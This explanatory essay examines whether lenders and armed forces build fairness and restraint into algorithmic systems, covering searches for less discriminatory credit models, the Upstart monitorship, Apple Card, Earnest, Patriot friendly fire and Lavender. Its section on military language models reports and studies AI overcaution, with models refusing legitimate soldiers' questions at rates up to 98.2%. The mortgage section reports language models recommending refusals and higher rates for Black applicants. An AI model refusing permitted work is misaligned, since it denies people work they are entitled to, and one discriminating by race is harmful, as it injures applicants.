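| Correct decisions | 84% | 84% |
| Approval rate, group A | 82% | 76% |
| Approval rate, group B | 70% | 76% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The bank makes 700 good loans and 60 bad ones with either model, so its profit is the same if the loans are of equal size. Model 2 is a less discriminatory alternative that costs the bank nothing. Some applicants are worse off, however, because Model 2 turns down 30 more of the reliable borrowers in group A while lending to 30 more in group B.

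Both groups in this example repay equally often. If they did not, a perfect model would approve them at different rates, and a lender might argue that any fairer model must be less accurate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows when that argument holds.

Suppose 450 of the 500 people in group A would repay, but only 400 of the 500 in group B. A perfect model approves exactly those 850 people, which leaves a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. The cheapest way to close it is to turn away 50 good borrowers in group A, who are 5.9% of all the good borrowers. If a model's score is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, the best possible score with no gap is

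1 − (n_A / n₊)(b_A − b_B) = 1 − (500/850)(0.9 − 0.8) = 0.941.

Here n_A is the size of group A, n₊ is the number of people who would repay, and b_A and b_B are the two groups' repayment rates. Any model that scores below 0.941 could in principle be replaced by one that does at least as well and has no gap. A model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters scores 0.6, far below 0.941, so the lender's argument fails.

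The result does not give the bank a way to find such a model, because the calculation assumes that the bank knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model of all is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a bank that knew the true odds of repayment could get very close in a reasonable time, so the difficulty of the search is a poor excuse for a lender not to search at all.

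They also tried a simple search on public data. They trained 10,000 models of each type, drew up to 100 at a time, kept the one with the smallest approval gap and tested it on people whose data had not been used in training or selection. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the search narrowed the gap by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The chosen model was slightly better at the task with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and slightly worse with logistic regression, a simpler method. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a tiny gap to begin with, the search made no reliable difference.

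With random forests, the search picked the model that proved fairest of the 100 on new people only 30% to 37% of the time. A bank that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later turn out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues suggest it may be a mistake to punish lenders for this. If courts did, every model a bank tested could become evidence against it, and its lawyers might advise it to test fewer.

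### What a thorough search finds

In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) set a stricter standard than equal accuracy. Compared with the original model, a fairer one could not reject more borrowers who would have repaid or approve more who would default, although they allowed half a percentage point of slack when the original was a random forest. An equally accurate model can still cost the lender money, because approving a defaulter costs more than rejecting a reliable borrower. By a common rule of thumb, a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default.

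Gillis and colleagues' software looks for the linear model (one that adds up weighted facts about an applicant) with the smallest gap in wrongful rejections. The search is exhaustive, so given enough time it either finds a fairer linear model or proves that there is none. The researchers ran 18 audits on three public datasets, with two types of original model and three situations: ordinary use, a lender tightening its criteria, and a move to customers who repay less often.

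The software found a fairer model every time. In one audit of records from the credit-scoring company FICO, the fairer model cut the gap in wrongful rejections between applicants with short credit files and everyone else from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. A short file is not a protected trait, but lenders use it as a stand-in for one in their own audits.

Those figures come from the records the software used in its search. On applicants held back for a final test, the new models still had smaller gaps in 15 of the 18 audits, but they also approved a larger share of defaulters than the originals did in 15 of the 18. Most of these models had met the standard during the search but missed it on the held-back applicants.

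In the final test of the FICO model, the gap fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points, but the share of defaulters approved rose from 11.6% to 12.6%, and the share of reliable borrowers rejected rose from 51.2% to 52.1%. Suppose 2,000 people apply and half of them would repay. The original model approves 488 reliable borrowers and 116 defaulters. If each default cancels the profit on three good loans, the lender is left with the profit on 488 − 348 = 140 loans. The fairer model approves 479 reliable borrowers and 126 defaulters, which leaves 479 − 378 = 101, about 28% less.

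The fairer model cut the lender's profit by 28%, though each error rate rose by only about one percentage point. If the profit from one good loan covers the loss from one default, as Kozodoi and colleagues roughly assumed, the same change cuts profit by only 5%. The final test included only about 2,100 people, so such small differences in error rates may be due to chance. A bank that tested its own models on so few people could not tell whether the fairer one would cost it a lot or nothing at all.

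Gillis and colleagues treat the model their software finds as evidence that a lender should return to its own model and build a better one. They do not recommend that the lender simply adopt the model the software finds.

A more traditional approach is to remove the inputs that cause a gap between groups. For the FinRegLab and Stanford University study *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) asked technology companies to propose fairer versions of several lending models, then tested the proposals on new data. Dropping the inputs most closely linked to the gap did little for fairness and often made the model much less accurate. This is probably because other inputs still stand in for race or sex, while the lender loses whatever the dropped inputs revealed about repayment.

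Automated searches did much better and still worked on a different mix of applicants. Some trained the model both to predict well and to keep the gap small, which gave the lender a range of trade-offs to choose from. Another method followed the advice of Hall and colleagues and searched without using race or sex, so that a separate compliance team could compare the results. No tool was best for every model and every measure of fairness.

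Complex models were generally more accurate and fairer than simple ones, so a bank might gain on both counts by replacing an old model. The seven companies included Zest AI, according to the longer report of the same title (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), but the researchers ran the fairness and accuracy tests themselves.

### Why a cheap alternative may go unused

These experiments used stored records, which leave out some of the costs a bank would face. A bank has no repayment records for the people it used to reject, so it cannot be sure how many will default if a fairer model approves them, and it may take years to find out. Kozodoi and colleagues add that replacing a model in use takes considerable effort and may need the regulator's approval.

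*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, but that companies facing lawsuits have had "little incentive" to look for one. "Nearly every" is stronger than the tests above support, given the failed search on German Credit and the extra defaulters in the FICO audit. The claim about incentives is easier to accept, because a rejected applicant can hardly find a better model without the bank's data, and a bank that never searches has no awkward results to hand over.

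Some lenders do accept a loss. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on applying the ban on unfair and deceptive practices to algorithms, describes three standards. A lender may consider an alternative model if it performs within one or two percentage points of the existing one, if the difference is within the margin of statistical error, or if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. Few lenders apply such rules rigidly. As the FICO example shows, a tolerance of one or two points could mean a trivial loss or a large one. The online lender Upstart and its outside monitor faced this question with a model in use.

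*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), for which the research group Upturn interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending, reports that practices varied widely and that lenders with similar models search in different ways. This suggests that cost alone does not determine how lenders search. The main driver of compliance work was examination by regulators.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

A language model can discriminate in lending even when nobody has trained it to make loans. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. The difference was largest for riskier loans and people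 with low credit scores. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions nearly eliminated the difference.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of models and found the same pattern in newer ones, whether the applicant's race was stated or only hinted at through a name and a location. Simple changes to the instructions still reduced the gap at little cost.

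An instruction of this kind is about the cheapest value a lender could build in. Its cost, C, is close to zero, so even a small chance of a penalty would justify it. But the lender first has to find out that its model needs the instruction, and it should test again whenever the supplier updates the model. Other experiments give reason to doubt that instructions fully solve the problem.

National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, a report on the early results, noted that lenders were not then relying on AI for key decisions about new mortgages. The audits therefore measured a risk before it reached many real applicants, which is the best time to find it. It also means no lender had yet shown whether it would run such a test without being asked.

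### Officers who trust the machine

A rule that an officer must approve each strike does little good if the officer never overrules the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, ten of them are wrong, and each review takes six minutes. The rule takes up ten hours of officers' time. If the officers catch eight of the ten mistakes, they spend 75 minutes of review for each mistake avoided. If they trust the software and catch only one, they spend ten hours to avoid one mistake. An army that looked only at the second result might drop the rule as a waste of time, even though better training would have made it worth keeping.

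Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on automation bias in nine countries, but soldiers may not respond to a machine's advice as other people do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group had a more accurate view of what AI can do and was less prone to automation bias. The study suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk of automation bias, but will not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion.

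An army would welcome this result for its own sake, but it offers limited reassurance because participants in an experiment do not have a commander waiting for the next target. *What is Human in Judgment?* also points out that senior officers may choose to use a flawed system. A well-trained operator can do little about that decision, and no test of operators will detect it.

### Simulated crises

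Rivera and co-authors ran language models through simulated crises in 2024. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Payne notes that much of the earlier research on AI and nuclear strategy had either theorised about how machines would reason or surveyed people about the idea. He instead observed the models' choices directly and concluded that their reasoning was sophisticated.

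Such experiments can reveal a dangerous tendency before an army buys the model. They cannot measure the losses that restraint might cause, because no one loses territory or a contract when a model backs down in a simulation. In a command post, officers would also weigh the model's advice against intelligence reports, legal advice and orders from above, and they might ask it to summarise the options rather than make a decision.

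Payne's review of earlier work cites experiments, including surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control. An opponent who faces a human leader can hope that the leader will hesitate. If the finding is right, a state that insists on human control gives up some of its power to deter, and better engineering would not remove that disadvantage. Payne calls the implications for crisis stability troubling.

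### Models that refuse to answer soldiers

AI companies train their models to decline some dangerous requests, but soldiers often ask about violence and weapons for legitimate reasons. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 public models and three military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. The models also deflected between 0% and 21.3% of questions without openly refusing.

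*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, produced far fewer refusals. The four models at the top of its list, Qwen 3 Next 80B (1.7%), DeepSeek R1 (1.3%), LLaMA 3 8B (1.1%) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (1.1%), each refused between six and nine of a little over 500 questions. The results probably differ so much because the two tests ask different things. The 98.2% also comes from the most reluctant model in the other test, and a typical model may refuse much less often.

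Refusals can do serious harm even when the average refusal rate is low. In *ARMOR 2025*, they tended to concentrate in high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Suppose an officer asks 200 questions a week and the model refuses three. If all three are about supplies, the officer loses a few minutes, but if one is about whether the rules allow a strike on a particular building, the officer has to find a lawyer or decide alone. The refusal may also leave the people in the building worse off, since the correct answer might have been that the rules forbade the strike.

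Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in this test. The most accurate models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4% across the categories, while the least accurate, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. A ministry that cared mainly about reliable advice would gain more by choosing an accurate model than one that never refuses.

The veterans' test counts only refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that answered every question, lawful or not, would get a perfect score. To show buyers and suppliers whether the training's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, a test would also have to include unlawful requests and count how many the model declined. The same missing information matters in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where refusals came up in court.

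## What lending systems in use have done

Experiments can show that a fairer credit model exists, but not that a lender would use it. Records of real lending are better evidence of that. Economists have compared the prices that millions of American borrowers paid for mortgages, and outsiders have examined the decisions or models of a few lenders.

### Interest rates that risk does not explain

A bank that charges a Black borrower more than a white one can usually say that the loan was riskier. For many US mortgages, economists can check that claim, because the bank does not bear the risk of default. It sells the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guarantee investors against default. They charge the bank a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

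Suppose two people with the same credit score each borrow $300,000 against homes of the same value. The bank pays the same fee for both loans and loses nothing if either borrower defaults. If it charges one of them 4% and the other 4.1%, the second pays about $300 a year more, and default risk cannot explain the difference.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that, across the market, Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Together the gaps cost minority borrowers more than $450m a year.

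Algorithms have only partly fulfilled some people's hope that they would narrow these gaps by replacing loan officers. Online lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders on some FHA loans, but similar gaps on the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. An online product, Rocket Mortgage, had the largest volume in the US market in 2018, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of an early version of the study.

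In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues suggested that algorithms may charge more where lenders face little competition, or to people who are unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm without data on race would then overcharge minority borrowers if they have fewer lenders to choose from or collect fewer quotes. They also found no discrimination by online lenders in approvals. A profit-seeking lender would produce this combination, because turning away a good borrower loses it a sale, whereas overcharging one earns it money. Becker's argument that discrimination is expensive for the company that practises it therefore applies better to approvals than to prices.

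The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 2019 draft put the yearly cost at $765m, far above the published figure. Borrowers can also pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, in return for a lower interest rate. If white borrowers do this more often, comparing rates alone will exaggerate the gap. Lenders may also have costs that the guarantee does not cover, such as the interest they lose when a borrower repays early. These objections weaken the claim that the whole gap is discrimination, but they are not evidence that lenders were trying to close it.

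### Who gains from a more accurate model

A bank usually adopts machine learning to predict default more accurately. Greater accuracy raises the price of credit for some people and lowers it for others, even if nobody at the bank intends this. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional models' predictions of default on US mortgages with those from machine learning, borrower by borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the use of machine learning.

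This can happen in two ways. A model can infer a borrower's race from other information, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it can be more flexible, fitting curved relationships where an older model fits a straight line. Flexibility can hurt one group even when the model infers nothing about who belongs to it. Fuster and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which one group's circumstances vary more than another's.

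Suppose borrowers who use about half of their credit limit default least, and the risk rises towards either extreme. A borrower's true chance of default is 4 + (d/20)² per cent, where d is the distance from 50% in percentage points. Half of group A use 30% of their limit and half use 70%, so d is 20 and each has a 5% chance of default. Half of group B use 10% and half use 90%, so d is 40 and each has an 8% chance.

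If the groups are the same size, the best straight line through these points is flat, and the old model gives everyone a 6.5% chance of default. A flexible model fits the curve, which lowers the estimate for group A to 5% and raises it for group B to 8%, although borrowers in both groups use half of the limit on average. The law's ban on using race doesn't change this result, because the model produces these estimates without using race.

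In this example the new prices are more accurate, and group B had been paying less than its risk justified. Bartlett's study looks for price differences that risk does not explain, while this one examines what happens when lenders measure risk better. A rate increase caused by triangulation would be harder to defend, because the lender would be charging people different rates based on something close to race itself.

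The effect on approvals was more encouraging. In a VoxEU column, Fuster and his co-authors explain that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a mortgage, and that the unequal effects appeared in the interest rates of people who got one. Lenders using a model can therefore approve more people from every group and still charge some of them more. This difference between approvals and rates may partly explain why Blattner and colleagues, in the tests described earlier, found complex models fairer than simple ones.

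This study predicts approvals and rates using a simplified model of competition between lenders and default records that leave out rejected applicants. If the predictions are right, a bank has a commercial reason to adopt machine learning and approve more minority applicants, but none to reduce the higher rates that some of them will pay.

### Getting inside a lender's model

Mortgage records show the price a borrower paid but not how the lender set it, which outsiders rarely see. Relman Colfax, a law firm that spent three years examining the online lender Upstart, suspected that many other companies would have refused to share similar data.

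The lenders that outsiders have examined are also not a random sample. Complaints about the Apple Card from well-connected customers led to an investigation of Goldman Sachs. Upstart agreed to monitoring after an advocacy group criticised it, and the Massachusetts attorney general investigated Earnest, a student lender. Complaints may lead investigators to lenders that are worse than average, while a lender that agrees to open its model may be better than average. These cases can show how a lender reasons about fairness and what makes it change, but not how many lenders have built fairness into their lending systems.

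### Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman set the credit policy and decided who got a card. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not explain why. One of Apple's founders described a similar experience with his own wife's limit. Within days Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing.

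The New York State Department of Financial Services cleared Goldman of discrimination in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, using regression to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and found that they had similar outcomes. Goldman also gave lawful reasons, such as a low credit score or missed payments, for each decision that people had complained about to the department. Spouses who shared a bank account often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

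A regression of this kind shows whether a bank treated similar applicants alike, but it cannot detect a disadvantage that comes from the credit characteristics themselves. If women have thinner credit records because their mortgages are in their husbands' names, the regression attributes their lower limits to those records. At Upstart, Relman Colfax instead measured approval gaps without adjusting for creditworthiness, because a fairer model may exist even when every criterion looks legitimate. The Apple Card result is good evidence that Goldman did not hold women to a different standard, but much weaker evidence that no fairer model was available.

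Goldman had built an ethical value into its lending before the investigation began, through a programme for keeping protected traits out of its model and preventing disparate impact. But New York's Department of Financial Services regularly examines the fair lending practices of every bank the state charters, including Goldman's, so the bank had good reason to expect an inspection.

A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, but not when it offers a low limit. The department criticised Goldman for launching a complex model without preparing for surprised customers, and said that internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date had made the problem worse. Goldman could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, so it could have explained them to customers earlier, but it had no reason to do so before the complaints became public.

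In June 2020 the companies introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected applicants instructions for improving their credit, such as paying off overdue debts, and approves those who complete them. By the time of the report more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The programme helps people whom the model turned down and brings Goldman new customers who have shown they can pay on time.

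### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart runs a platform on which banks and investors fund consumer loans. Its model uses information about a borrower's education to help predict whether they will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

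Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes two changes Upstart made before the testing began. Upstart started grouping colleges by their graduates' average income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000.

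Upstart made these changes after public criticism and letters from senators, without an order from a court or regulator. It also had a regulatory reason to look for fairer models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had given it a no-action letter, a form of regulatory relief for new products. According to the CFPB, the letter required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives.

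The monitor found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, low enough under its rules to require a search for a fairer model. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. The monitor's software tried many subsets of the existing inputs, adjusted the training settings, and measured each new model's accuracy and its approval gaps. The monitor would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group or predicted risk much less accurately for one group than for others. However, it never checked whether the model it came to favour met the second condition.

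The monitor concentrated on two candidates, which it compared with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with a ratio of at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual return to banks and investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

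Upstart earns a fee on each loan that an applicant accepts, so both models would have directly increased its income. In the terms used earlier, Upstart would have collected much of R, while its partners, the banks and investors, would have borne the loss, C. But Upstart needs their money, and they would probably invest elsewhere if the loans kept returning less than they expected. A company in this position has to care about its partners' profits almost as much as its own.

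The estimated losses are probably too high. To calculate them, the monitor assumed that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower, which makes any other model look worse by definition. But the existing model overestimated defaults, and the calculation leaves out good borrowers whom that model rejected. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying who would default, so it was unlikely to lead to loans that people could not repay. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who defaulted, but it was less likely to wrongly classify reliable borrowers as defaulters.

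Relman Colfax also tested whether a measured loss of accuracy persists when a model is used on later borrowers. It trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other borrowers from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously, partly because it had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

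### Why Upstart and its monitor could not agree

Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should be prepared to lose for a fairer model. Upstart compares two models on the same samples of borrowers to see whether one is consistently better. The monitor asked whether the fairer model's error fell within the range Upstart could already expect from its existing model.

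Suppose the existing model's error on five samples of borrowers is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and a fairer model does 5 points worse on each. Upstart's method would reject the fairer model, because the difference is the same every time. But the existing model's average of 500 is itself uncertain. Its standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value, is the standard deviation of the five results divided by the square root of five:

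15.8 / √5 ≈ 7 points.

The fairer model's average is 505, less than 7 points away, so the monitor's method would accept it.

With Upstart's real data, the standard error was 10 points. Model 2, at 4.8, was within this limit and Model 4, at 15.3, was outside it. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so it never rejected Model 2 itself. It did reject the rule that would have required it to adopt similar models in future.

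Upstart's method is the better test of which model is more accurate, because a difficult sample hurts both models and the effect cancels out. But it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, which is what the monitor wanted to know. The monitor's limit, however, depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 samples instead of five, it would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely pass. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow. A limit based on lost profit would not depend on the amount of testing.

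Upstart typically switches to a more accurate model only if the improvement is at least 1 point, because updates cost money. It therefore gives up a little accuracy, but much less than Model 2 would have required.

Upstart told the monitor that a conventional bank might tolerate some loss of accuracy, but that its own business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible for its lenders and investors. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that accepts a 5% fall in accuracy between development and later testing, and then allows the same fall when it considers a fairer model. In the monitor's experience, fairer models often perform worse on the lender's chosen measure, because developers have tuned the existing model for that measure. In the experiments, by contrast, a search found fairer models without losing accuracy. A lender that refuses any loss will rarely adopt a fairer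 model, and the monitor warned that such a lender's testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It agreed to search for alternatives whenever the adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90, and it tightened its rules on inputs that might reveal an applicant's age. It also developed its own search method, which it said could substantially reduce disparities, although the monitor did not verify this. Upstart planned to use the new method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operational costs.

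It also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows for disadvantaged groups. Applicants from certain neighbourhoods would have received lower rates from lending partners that chose to take part. Only those partners would have borne the cost, whereas a less accurate model would have imposed it on all of them. The monitor and the advocacy groups chose not to endorse the proposal.

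Fairness was a real but limited priority for Upstart. The company opened its model to years of outside testing, changed how it used education data and let an independent monitor publish the results. National Mortgage News reports that it called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge". But Upstart would not commit to a rule that might have cost its investors a few per cent of their profit. The estimated cost of Model 2 is close to the 4.91% that Kozodoi and colleagues found in their experiments, which suggests that even a modest cost can deter a lender that takes fairness testing seriously from making such a commitment.

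### Earnest

Earnest, a private student lender, had done no such testing, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. In July 2025 the office announced that the company would pay $2.5m and change its practices (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes two main rules. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore receive different scores because other people from their colleges had defaulted at different rates, much as in Phelps's model of group averages. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often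 than white ones. A separate rule automatically rejected any non-citizen without a green card before Earnest considered whether the person could repay.

The attorney general also found gaps between Earnest's policies and its conduct. Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but never received one. Until 2018 underwriters could override the model, and an applicant might get a discount for working at a top law firm. When staff rejected someone, they chose the reason from a menu that left out some of the education variables in the model. If the true reason was missing, they picked another, so some applicants received the wrong explanation.

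The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year, keep an inventory of them, appoint a team to oversee them and use models that people can interpret. Earnest must also report to the attorney general for several years. It may not use the cohort default rate, a college's rank or the green card rule. The terms set no maximum approval gap, so they do not resolve the question on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed.

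The press release says that Earnest "will" stop using the cohort default rate and the green card rule, but according to the settlement it had already stopped using the first in September 2017 and the second in June 2023. Neither document gives Earnest's reasons. It may have had doubts about fairness, found a better predictor or feared an investigation, so dropping the rules is poor evidence of any of these motives. The requirement to test is the larger change, and it came from the state. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a note by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, places the case among several actions that states took while federal enforcement was shrinking.

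The $2.5m payment alone gives other lenders only a weak reason to start testing their models. A lender that puts the chance of a similar settlement at 5% a year has an expected payment of $125,000 a year (0.05 × $2.5m). The settlement also requires Earnest to pay for staff, tests and reports, but a lender that tested its models from the start would have most of those costs anyway.

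## What military systems in use have done

The outside examinations of Upstart and Earnest have no close military equivalent. When a weapon kills the wrong people, the armed force that fired it usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish. The changes it makes afterwards can still reveal its priorities, but how much they reveal depends on who died, because an army has a stronger reason to stop killing its own side than to protect strangers.

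### Patriot in 2003

The US Army used Patriot, an air defence system, to shoot down ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. If self-interest is ever enough to make a military build restraint into its weapons, it should be enough when those weapons could kill its own side.

The Patriot missile system fires in semi-automatic mode only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. By Hawley's account, there was little else to hit there, and a nuclear war would have made almost any risk acceptable. Patriot works much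 lower, among ordinary aircraft, and in its first guidance, in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to control every step. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but the warning had no effect.

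The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, so this mistake happened on only about one flight in 20,000, but it accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. When real targets are scarce, even a very rare error can account for a large share of what a weapon shoots at. The same applies to software that searches a whole population for a small number of fighters.

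In the first incident, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and its crew treated the shot as self-defence. Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked again. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F-18 instead. The commanders had required a human decision, but the officer who made it either did not know or did not remember that his order would let the launchers fire.

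The board criticised an operating method that was "largely automatic" and training that taught operators to trust the software. It also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The same fault had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

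### Cheap fixes and expensive ones

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This rule was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. It could have led to deaths, because a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives, and Hawley thought it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but the Air Force could not have known that, so it accepted a greater risk from the enemy in order to stop killing allies.

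The Army made changes too. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught operators to question how Patriot had classified an object. But according to Hawley, it did not make training much longer, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In later tests of new software, crews made similar mistakes, especially in situations they had not rehearsed. Hawley thought the official requirement for "positive human control" could be met by little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

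So the Army was more willing to adopt cheap fixes than expensive ones, even though its own side was at risk. A new rule costs little to write, whereas longer training and longer postings cost money every year. The benefit is avoiding an accident, which may be long after the commander who paid for the training has moved on.

The manufacturer had even less reason to act. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the second shot, although Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Blaming an operator takes attention away from the design. *Machine Failing* (2024) studies how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Its four cases include Patriot and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew for the collision, but later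 investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Hawley also blamed the way the Pentagon develops weapons. Its programme offices mostly track schedules and funding, and by the time real operators test a system there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which people neglect whatever their employer does not measure.

### Lavender

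In Gaza, the people at risk from military AI were outside the army that used it. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The investigation, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience of using AI to generate targets. The list included as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspects to their homes, where the army could bomb them at night with their families present.

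Abraham reported that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source described the human reviewer as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 reported an error rate of 10%. The commentary also includes the Israeli military's response that intelligence officers use AI, but its output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions.

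The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. But the review matters to the person on the list only if it could have saved him. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would not show whether a man is a fighter.

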